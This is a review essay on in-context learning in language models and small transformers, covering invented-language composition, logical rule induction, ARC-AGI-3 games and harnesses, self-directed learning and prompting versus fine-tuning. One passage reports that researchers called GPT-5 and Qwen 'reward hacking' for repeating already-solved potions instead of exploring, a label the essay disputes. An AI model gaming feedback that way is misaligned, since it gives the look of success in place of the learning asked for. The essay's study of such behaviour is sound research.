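Lake and Baroni had acknowledged much of this limit. They wrote that meta-learning works when a new problem falls within the distribution of the training problems, even if the command differs from all the examples in the prompt. Irie and Lake (2024) defend the approach more generally in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*. They argue that ordinary training neither rewards a network for combining new words nor gives it practice at doing so, and that earlier failures have therefore led researchers to underestimate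 what networks can learn. On this account, the network could not learn "four times" because it lacked practice with it. The defence is consistent, but a network that needs practice at each number still differs greatly from a person, who presumably does not need it.

So the experiment shows that a standard transformer can learn to combine new words from a few examples, within a family of languages it was trained on. It does not show that such training guarantees systematic composition, which an answer to the 1988 charge would require. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, GPT-4, a general language model, scored only 58% on the invented-language task in Lake and Baroni's supplementary tests, though that model dates from 2023.

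### Inferring logical rules from labelled objects

Language models without any special training have done better at inferring logical rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) reused an experiment that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016. Participants saw sets of one to five objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and had to decide which ones were "wudsy". After each set they found out the right answers. For each of the experiment's 112 rules, Loo and colleagues had about 22 people's responses to a list of 25 sets.

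Thirty-four of the rules used only the object's own features, combined with "and", "or", "not" or "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), as in "circle or blue". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same colour as another object". These need first-order logic, which adds "all" and "there is" to these connectives.

Loo and colleagues gave ten language models the same sets, with each object described in text, such as "medium blue rectangle". The prompt included the correct labels of all earlier sets. The table shows percentage accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for people, four of the models, and a Bayesian model that searches over symbolic rules.

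| Learner | Rules about one object | Rules that depend on the set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.7 | 73.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9 | 78.4 |
| GPT-2 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
| Bayesian model | 99.4 | 88.1 |

On rules about one object, the three stronger language models did at least as well as people. Their scores on the other rules are harder to interpret because GPT-2, a far weaker model that could read only the first 14 sets, still reached 71%. Much of the accuracy on these rules may therefore come from cruder cues, such as how often the answer is "true".

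#### Different rules behind similar answers

The Bayesian model builds rules from a fixed set of logical parts, uses Bayes' rule to weigh them against the labels, and favours short ones. To compare these rules with GPT-4's, Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each new set.

A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rule for about 96% of objects. The stated rules were often wrong. After the last set, GPT-4 stated a rule equivalent to the true one for 44% of the rules about one object, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. For rules that depend on the set, the figures were 0% for GPT-4 and 23% for the Bayesian model.

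The two also failed in different ways. GPT-4 usually listed combinations of features from earlier examples. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it proposed "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))", which fitted only 35% of the earlier labels. The Bayesian model proposed "not larger than any object in the set", which is correct. When the true rule picked out the only blue circle in a set, GPT-4 proposed "small blue circle" and the Bayesian model proposed "larger than itself". Nothing is larger than itself, so the Bayesian model's rule labels no object wudsy. It still fitted 97% of the labels because so few objects were wudsy, which shows that a model can have high accuracy without finding the rule.

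Nobody knows which kind of rule people use. Piantadosi and colleagues asked their participants to describe their rules, but the descriptions were much vaguer than the participants' choices. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also string features together instead of looking for a short rule. One could test this with objects for which the two accounts predict different answers. For the rule "the same colour as another object", GPT-4 proposed "large circle or medium triangle or (small circle and (not green))". Two large green triangles in one set would be wudsy under the true rule but not under GPT-4's. People did learn the true rule, which suggests that they don't always rely on lists of features.

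#### Fit to human answers

A model can be as accurate as people but make different mistakes, so Loo and colleagues also measured R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities account for. If half the participants call an object wudsy, a well-fitting model gives that answer a probability of about one half. Kevin Ellis earlier reported an R² of only about 0.42 for GPT-4 on this task.

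To get a closer fit, Loo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-7B on human answers, then tested it on lists of objects it had not seen. The fine-tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers and fit them significantly better than the Bayesian model did. Fine-tuning on the correct labels instead made the model more accurate, but it then accounted for only 57.6% of the variation, so the close match did not come simply from learning the rules better.

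The Bayesian model's settings also came from human data, which makes the comparison fairer. It is still not quite equal, because fine-tuning changed about 140 million weights, or 2% of the language model's seven billion. The fine-tuned model achieved the high fit, but the evidence for in-context learning comes from the accuracy of the models without fine-tuning.

Loo and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model had only learned habits for particular rules. They left 20 of the 112 rules out of the fine-tuning, and the fit on those 20 hardly changed. But the omitted rules shared parts with the others. None of the 112 rules referred to the majority or minority colour, and on rules that did, the fine-tuned model behaved almost exactly like the original. As in the invented languages, the effect of training extended to new combinations of familiar parts but not to new parts.

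Loo and colleagues conclude that language models may offer a different theory of human logic rather than another way to implement the symbolic one. The difference in stated rules supports this, but they say they cannot tell where that difference comes from. The language model might use different logical concepts from the Bayesian model, or it might use the same concepts but choose between rules differently.

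#### Choosing which examples to see

In both experiments the researchers chose the examples. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested newer models on a task where the learner chooses them. One of four buttons lights up red on 90% of presses, and the other three on 50%. The player presses buttons between two and 15 times, with some unavailable on each turn, and then names the 90% button. People succeeded in about 61% of games, roughly the same as the best language models. The best possible strategy would succeed in 67.8%.

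Long reasoning before each answer greatly improved the models' use of the evidence, and several then equalled or surpassed people. It helped much less with choosing a button, which every model did worse than people. The task involves no new words or logical rules, so its results don't bear directly on the earlier ones. But they suggest that experiments with ready-made examples leave out a part of learning that people are still better at.

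### Where the human ability comes from

The participants in the invented-language experiment had no special training for the task, while the network had 100,000 practice problems. One explanation is that people had already practised before the experiment. Lake and Baroni point out that children aren't born able to combine functions as adults do, that they get better at learning words with age, and that mathematics, logic and programming take years of schooling. Irie and Lake describe this as human meta-learning, in which everyday life provides both the practice and the reason to improve.

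The networks show that this explanation is possible, but not that it is likely. Like the coloured-animal network that Russin and colleagues meta-trained, they gained the ability through practice, but Lake and Baroni concede that no child practises on thousands of related grammars. The improvement with age is also consistent with the brain maturing independently of practice. Irie and Lake note that children learn language from millions of words, while the best language models need trillions. A substantial inherited contribution could help explain that gap, although children also learn from much besides text.

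Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, argues for such a contribution. The proposal is that evolution gave people a bias to treat language as a guide to action, much as developers fine-tune language models on many pairs of instructions and responses. Kumar reports no new experiment but draws on several kinds of evidence:

- Adults often perform a new task correctly on the first attempt after hearing the instructions, while macaques need many trials to learn even simple pairings.
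- Kanzi, a bonobo, could follow dozens of simple English commands, but only about as well as a toddler.
- Children who watch an adult do a task copy even the pointless steps, whereas chimpanzees in the same experiment skipped them.
- Dogs follow human pointing better than chimpanzees do, and puppies do so better than wolf pups of a similar age.
- The front of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in setting up new tasks, is disproportionately large in humans.

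The comparison between puppies and wolf pups is the most useful evidence that selection can produce a bias towards human signals, particularly because at least some of the wolves had grown up with people. But following a pointing hand is very different from working out what "blicket" means. The evidence from adults has a different weakness, because they have had decades of practice with instructions that the macaques lack.

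Kumar's evidence is mostly about paying attention to a teacher and following instructions. A tendency to do this could explain why people in Lake and Baroni's experiment immediately accepted that strange words were commands with meanings, but not how they inferred those meanings from examples and combined them. Practice is the better-supported explanation for that part of the ability, although most of the evidence comes from neural networks.

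Kumar predicts that the bias will appear early in life and that instruction-following will then grow with language. The second prediction can't distinguish between the two views, because children who know more language have also had more practice following instructions. The first could, if toddlers followed new kinds of instruction before they had much experience with any.

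## Unfamiliar games played without instructions

In the experiments with invented commands and labelled objects, people at least knew what kind of answer to give. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games, human and model players get no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. They have to find out by trying things, so what a model can learn from its context depends on its own earlier moves.

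Between March and September 2026, the best language model's score rose from below 1% to 62.7%, or to 99.9% with a different harness. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers between steps. The weights stayed fixed during play, so any learning during play happened in context. These results are the best evidence so far that in-context learning extends to rules a model has to discover for itself. It is harder to establish how new those rules were to the models.

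### From grid puzzles to games

François Chollet began the ARC series in 2019 with puzzles made of coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The winning program in a 2020 competition solved only about 20% of the puzzles. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version and 90.4% on a harder one from 2025, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The designers chose the examples in these puzzles, as in most of the experiments described so far.

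*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the move from puzzles to games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. In ls20, a game used as an example in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, and touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol. The player can also run out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

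The designers assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have symmetries, things fall, and some objects pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The first level is easy enough that a player may pass it by luck, and later levels combine several mechanics. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs together.

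Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones.

### The human baseline and the score

The foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with no instructions and one attempt at each. It considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of ten people completed every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

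The baseline for a level comes from the people who completed it. The foundation ranks them by their number of actions and takes the middle one, or the slower of the middle two. A model's credit for the level is

credit = (baseline actions / model's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the credit is (10/20)² = 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason at any length between them. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%.

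Later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21 = 29%. The overall score is the average across games.

A model that needs fewer actions than the baseline earns a bonus, which stops growing when the ratio of baseline actions to model actions reaches 1.15. The paper's formula squares this capped ratio, which gives a maximum of 132%, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference hardly matters, because a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of completed levels. The definitions here come from the foundation's paper of April 2026. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described a stricter system, with the second-best of ten players as the baseline and no bonus.

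A forum user, momom2, fairly objects that this method all but guarantees a high human score, because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above average human performance. Even compared with the 48% figure, the best models were far behind when they scored below 1%.

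### The scores from March to September 2026

The table shows results on the semi-private games with what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | March | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | March | 0.20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

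*OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by Alberto, reports smaller steps in between, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 1.5%. Accounts differ slightly on the early figures, but every model in March scored below 1%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the 62.7% score, as well as 99.9% for the same model on the same games with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those two scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%.

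ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Both figures come from the Provider Adapter, not from the run that scored 62.7%. The baseline again includes only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra. But the human testers earned five dollars for each game they completed and nothing for using few actions, so they had little reason to think before trying a key, which makes the comparison easier.

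ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in the games they solved.

Later results come mostly from systems built specially for the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that an openly available model with custom software scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. The first interim winner had scored 1.21. The competition allows one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. On the public games, the same software cleared 143 of 183 levels.

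### What a model keeps between moves

The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model writes in its visible reply. After each move, it discards the private reasoning the model produced before replying. The Provider Adapter keeps this reasoning from one request to the next. It also condenses the earlier part of a conversation that has grown too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

In July, OpenAI researchers found that the official harness let GPT-5.6 Sol see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames. When the researchers retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3%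 to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every level, including with reasoning off. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none. One possible explanation, which ARC Prize did not test, is that a model with reasoning off works things out in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model that reasons briefly in private loses most of its conclusions.

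The foundation had originally refused to count scores from any special harness because of an experiment with harness software that Duke University researchers had built around three public games. On a variant of one game, the software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The strategies that people had put into the software evidently did not transfer.

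Retaining a model's own reasoning is different because it adds no knowledge of the games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It keeps the Standard harness so that every company's models are tested alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with its own notes.

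The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers kept their thoughts from one key press to the next. The Standard harness requires a model to learn the game and also to decide, at every move, what to write down for later, so a low score can come from a failure at either. A high score on either harness must still come from information the model gathered during play or from what it knew beforehand.

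A model can also score low because it misreads the screen. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the opening level of ls20, where the human baseline is about 10 actions. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it received the frame as a table of numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when it received an image. Banwait ran only one trial in each format, so the figures are only suggestive. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 did well on one game with the Duke software and the usual format. But that software let the model run code on its records of the game, which may have helped it interpret the screen.

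### Wrong theories and compact models

Recordings of the games show more about learning than the scores do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' stated reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the results. The models usually noticed what a single action did, but were much worse at fitting such observations into an account of the whole game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 saw within six steps that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

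They also kept wrong theories after the evidence contradicted them. In ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character, because the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus switched to clicking each target in order to "fill" it, and never recovered. As with the logical rules in the earlier experiment, a correct result did not mean that the model had found the right rule.

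GPT-5.5 had the opposite problem. In ar25, where the player lines up shapes and their mirror images, it identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other possibilities, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. It treated ls20 as a version of Breakout. This looks like task recognition with the wrong task identified. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because its explanations came from a separate test mode in which it was asked for them.

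Zeng and colleagues tested what would help. Their harness, Schema, requires the model to write its theory of the game as a program that predicts the next frame. The harness then works in four steps:

- it runs the program on every past move and reports wrong predictions;
- it lets the model search for a plan inside the program, at no cost in actions;
- it carries out the plan one move at a time;
- it stops at the first move whose result differs from the prediction.

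Schema raised the scores of four model configurations on the public games from a range of 1.2% to 20.2% with the basic harness to a range of 86.1% to 99.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% with ordinary coding tools and 99.2% with Schema.

The researchers then removed one part at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model wrote its theory in ordinary prose, to 62.3% without the check against past moves, and to 59.2% without the planning tools. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the harness no longer stopped a plan after a wrong prediction. In that condition, 58% of all actions came after a wrong prediction within the same plan. In one level of ls20, the model acted as if it could reuse the refuelling stations, continued for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction and ran out of energy.

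This is better evidence than the replays, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect. It suggests that earlier models could often form a good theory but did not reliably test it or act on the result. But the experiment used public games, which Schema's designers could have studied. They also tested Schema on a different benchmark, DiG-bench, whose games consist of short strings of symbols with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 11 of its 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema, which makes overfitting to the first set of games a less likely explanation.

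Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3 without Schema. ARC Prize describes notes in which Astra reduced a game to a few symbols. In s5i5, it recorded the coordinates of each control, the current lengths of the moving parts and an ordered plan: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to solve the mazes in tu93, then added combat rules and moving patrols as it encountered them. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened on screen, which is the check that Schema enforces.

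Such notes are good evidence that Astra tracked the rules of the particular game, because the same notation would be useless in a game with different mechanics, and in tu93 the model had to extend its programs during play. The notes don't show how much of the theory came from the game and how much from training.

### New rules or a familiar kind of game

There is a strong case that models learn at least the individual rules of a game while playing it. The semi-private games are not on the web, the designers made each one different, and solving one does not give the solution to the next. Unless the games have leaked, a model can't recall the answers.

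Training on similar games could still make the task much easier. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how developers could ask a model to invent and solve puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles, a new one would usually resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with the older grid puzzles. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by name when the prompt contained only numbers, and matched numbers to colours in the same way as the published puzzles. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much that familiarity raised its score.

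The same suspicion applies to Claude Opus 5's results on the games, because Anthropic developed the model after the games' format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports an independent check by Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other leading models, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

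The model stated that game's hidden rules correctly before its first move. It can't have learned them by exploring, so it must have recognised the type of game, though nobody outside Anthropic knows what it was trained on. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. He noted that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower overall score. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though by less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

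Astra's efficiency is also ambiguous. The experiments with small networks showed that a learner needs less evidence to identify a familiar task than to work out a new one. If Astra needs only half as many actions as people, it may be better at drawing conclusions from each observation, or it may have started with a better idea of how such games work. People bring expectations too, and many of the testers had presumably played video games.

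Before Astra's release, ARC Prize had argued that the reasoning of AI systems depends on their knowledge. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these systems reliably automate a field only if their training data cover it well enough and it provides feedback that a program can check. They claimed that human reasoning is not bound to knowledge in this way. The claim about AI is plausible, but it is hard to test without an independent measure of coverage, because one can explain any failure by poor coverage and any success by good coverage. Astra's score would count against the claim if its training contained nothing like these games, but would support it if the training contained thousands of them. The claim about humans looks too strong, since the human advantage in tasks such as recognising a new letter owes a good deal to what people already know.

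The two readings are partly compatible. In the invented-language experiment, practice on 100,000 languages produced a network that could learn a new one from its prompt. Training on many games could likewise produce a model that can work out new games, but only within some range. To find that range, one could reverse a single convention in a game that a model solves, for example by making the refuelling stations drain energy. A model that relies on the genre should then waste many actions before it adjusts, while one that relies on its observations should adjust after its first visit to a station.

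ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not treat it as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. This position is reasonable even if Astra learned every game from scratch, because working out a closed game in a few hundred moves is only one kind of learning.

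### Choosing what to practise

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal, but players aren't told what it is. Outside such games, learners often have to decide what is worth learning. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) compared how 175 people and five models made this choice in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*.

The task was a game about brewing potions. On each trial the player chose one of six potions, then picked two or four ingredients and found out whether they were the right ones in the right order. Some of the harder recipes built on easier ones. After a short practice, players had 144 trials to use as they liked, and they earned nothing extra for learning. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new ones that followed from the others.

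People brewed the chosen potion correctly on 40% of the free trials. On the test, they got 64% of the six familiar recipes right and 15% of the new ones. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people on the free trials, where they tended to choose easy potions and repeat ones they had already solved, but they did much worse on the test than on the free trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception and recalled the six recipes almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, had low success rates even on the potions they chose.

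Many people also searched for recipes in a fixed order, trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. Searching this way requires remembering only the last combination. None of the models searched this way, even when the researchers shortened the models' context to approximate the limits of human memory.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as "reward hacking", meaning that the models exploited known solutions to get positive feedback. The term seems harsh, since nobody had asked the models to learn all six recipes, and a player who wants successful potions has good reason to keep brewing one that works. Notably, many people explored anyway, without any reward for it.

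The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, its performance dropped less at the test and its score on the new recipes became similar to people's, but its choice of potions changed little. Replacing the potions with nonsense words did not change the main result. The newer GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played through the same kind of screen they had used.

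GPT-5 spent few trials on most of the recipes, so its low test scores do not show that it was bad at learning them. One could test its learning separately by putting a person's whole series of choices and results into its prompt and then giving it the same test. If it did as well as that person, its own choice of what to practise would explain its low scores.

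## The same new information given in the prompt and by training

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model has to gather its own information. In other settings, the user often already has the information, such as a list of facts or a manual, and can either put it in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. Large models usually use text more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when they are fine-tuned on it, but they retain nothing from the prompt once it is removed. Fine-tuning has a lasting effect, but it often helps only with questions similar to the training sentences. Both patterns have exceptions, which depend largely on what the model was trained to do earlier.

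### Reversing a fact

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model the same invented facts by each route. One set held 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The researchers either put the comparisons in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash or fine-tuned the model on them, repeating each one ten times with different opening words. They then tested which of two statements the model found more probable:

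- glon are less dangerous than femp;
- glon are more dangerous than femp.

Anyone who can see the original sentence can swap the two names, change "more" to "less" and choose the first statement. This is harder after fine-tuning because the original sentence trains the network to continue "femp are more dangerous than" with "glon", but not to continue "glon are" with "less". When the sentence is in the prompt, the network can attend to both names, whichever came first.

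Berglund and colleagues named this failure the "reversal curse". Lampinen and colleagues also used Berglund's dataset of 3,600 statements about fictional celebrities. One statement might say that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the model a description and asked it to pick the right name from four, so guessing would give 25%. Gemini's accuracy was close to perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but close to zero after fine-tuning on it.

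A model that had failed to learn the reversal would score about 25%, as Gemini did before any training. The fine-tuned model scored lower because the data also included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The model always chose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on which wrong answers the test offers. If all four names had come from the first group, the fine-tuned model might well have scored near chance, which would still be a clear failure.

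The prompt had a smaller advantage in the femp and glon comparisons. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that nonsense words make a long prompt harder to use, so they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. Accuracy from the prompt fell significantly. Even information in the prompt is easier for the model to use when it resembles what the model learned in training.

### Deductions from several facts

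Another test required the model to combine two statements. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it follows that all troff are yomp, and the model had to assign this conclusion a higher probability than five other statements about troff and yomp. The model did better than chance after fine-tuning on the two statements, but much better when they were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model may have relied on association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a higher probability to "All X include Z" just because the words are associated. Relying on association gives the wrong answer for most other kinds of syllogism, such as those with "some" in place of "all".

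The most realistic dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The relations were real, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". Putting articles in the prompt again worked better overall than training on them, even though the researchers put only an eighth of the articles there because the model did worse with longer prompts.

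Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals on this dataset. The researchers think that related facts can help the model reach the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" is not directly trained to say that eagles are birds, but if it also learns that eagles have wings, it can associate eagles with birds. The reversal curse is therefore less absolute than the celebrity experiment suggests. Fine-tuning and prompting both did badly on categories for which the articles gave only the parent category, so that the model had to infer everything else.

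The advantage of the prompt over fine-tuning also depends on the model. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse when the information was in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on it. Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, but other researchers had already found both the reversal curse and successful reversal in context in several models.

### Adding inferences to the training data

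Lampinen and colleagues used the flexibility of in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a language model draw inferences from the training data in context, then fine-tuned on the original data and the inferences together. In the local version of this method, the model rephrased and reversed one sentence at a time. For example, from "trillips are taller than zax" it should derive "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, the model read the whole dataset along with one chosen document and wrote out what followed from combining them.

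Fine-tuning on the expanded data brought accuracy close to that of prompting on the celebrity reversals and above it on many of the other tests. It even improved answers to questions that only rephrased a training sentence. Everything in the extra data followed from the original sentences about the invented world, but the extra data stated these consequences explicitly, so the network could learn them directly.

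Training on the expanded data also worked better when the researchers split each document into separate sentences. They suggest that when a fact and its rephrasing appear side by side, the first makes the second easy to predict, so the network learns little from the second. Russin and colleagues likewise proposed that small prediction errors lead to weak retention.

This is a good practical remedy, but it does not make learning in the weights as flexible as learning in context. If the expanded data already include the statement that glon are less dangerous than femp, the fine-tuned model only has to memorize it. The model that wrote the extra sentences had already made the reversal in context, and any consequence it missed is still absent from the training data.

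### The same examples in the same order

Tests of facts and deductions reveal little about how learning progresses, because a model either has the relevant sentence or lacks it. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a task in which each example adds a little information. The input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the answer was one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud". If we plot the pairs on a square grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and only its angle differs between versions of the task.

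The researchers gave Llama3-8B up to 200 examples of each label. For each number of examples, they either put the examples in the prompt or fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them in the same order. They then tested all 10,000 pairs. Accuracy rose at similar speeds and reached similar levels with both methods, but the mistakes differed.

With the examples in the prompt, the model tended to answer according to which of the two numbers was larger, which is correct when the line runs at 45 degrees. When the true angle was 30 degrees, the model behaved as though the line were steeper, and when it was 60 degrees, as though the line were shallower. The fine-tuned model also did best at certain angles, but it was less biased towards 45 degrees.

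A model can have such a bias and still score high accuracy. Suppose the true line passes through the middle of the grid at 30 degrees. The pair (90, 80) then lies above the line but below the diagonal, so comparing the two numbers gives the wrong label. But only about 11% of pairs lie between the two lines, so a model that ignored the examples' angle and just compared the numbers would still score about 89%.

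The prompt also made the model sensitive to patterns in the labels. When the examples strictly alternated between the two labels and ended with the second, the model gave the first label to every query, even pairs that appeared in the prompt with the second label. This is pattern completion, because the model continued the alternation regardless of the numbers. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

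Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's activations. After fine-tuning, activations in the middle layers pointed in one of two opposite directions, depending on the label, so most other differences between the inputs had disappeared. When the examples were in the prompt, the activations kept more information about each pair. The researchers suggest that this could explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises worse, since a network that keeps little besides the label has less information for answering a different question. They acknowledge that the evidence is correlational, and their prediction that fine-tuning would make transfer to other tasks harder remains untested.

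In both papers, the same data led to different generalisation when given in the prompt than when used for training. The papers differ on how the two methods compare as more examples are added. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented operation on formulas that turns 3x² into 5x⁴. The coefficient becomes 3 + 2 and the exponent rises by two. With few examples, Gemini did better when they were in the prompt, but adding more hardly helped, while fine-tuning on more examples kept improving its performance. Confavreux and colleagues found that additional examples gave similar improvement by both methods.

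The papers also seem to disagree about whether prompting or training is more flexible, since Lampinen and colleagues emphasise the prompt's success and Confavreux and colleagues its stronger biases. I think the same cause can explain both findings. A model reading a prompt relies heavily on operations it learned in pretraining. One such operation is reversing a comparison, which gives the right answer about femp and glon. The model also learned to judge which number is larger, and this gives the wrong answer about a line at 30 degrees. Confavreux and colleagues draw a related conclusion, that the model infers the task using priors from pretraining and does not literally run gradient descent.

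### When the weights generalise better

If the prompt's advantage comes from earlier practice, a network without that practice should not show it. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, where they trained small transformers from scratch to rank seven handwritten characters, A to G. The networks saw only comparisons between neighbours, such as A > B and B > C, and then had to compare characters further apart.

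One network learned a single, fixed ranking in its weights. It then judged the new pairs correctly more often than chance, and did better the further apart the characters were in the ranking, as people and animals do. A simple way to fit all the neighbouring comparisons is to give each character a score. If A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, the network can also compare A with C.

The other network was given a new ranking in every prompt and was always asked about neighbours. It learned to copy the label of the matching pair with induction heads. The prompt contains no label for B and D, so the network was at chance on pairs like this. It did better only on pairs with A or G, because comparisons with these end items need no chaining.

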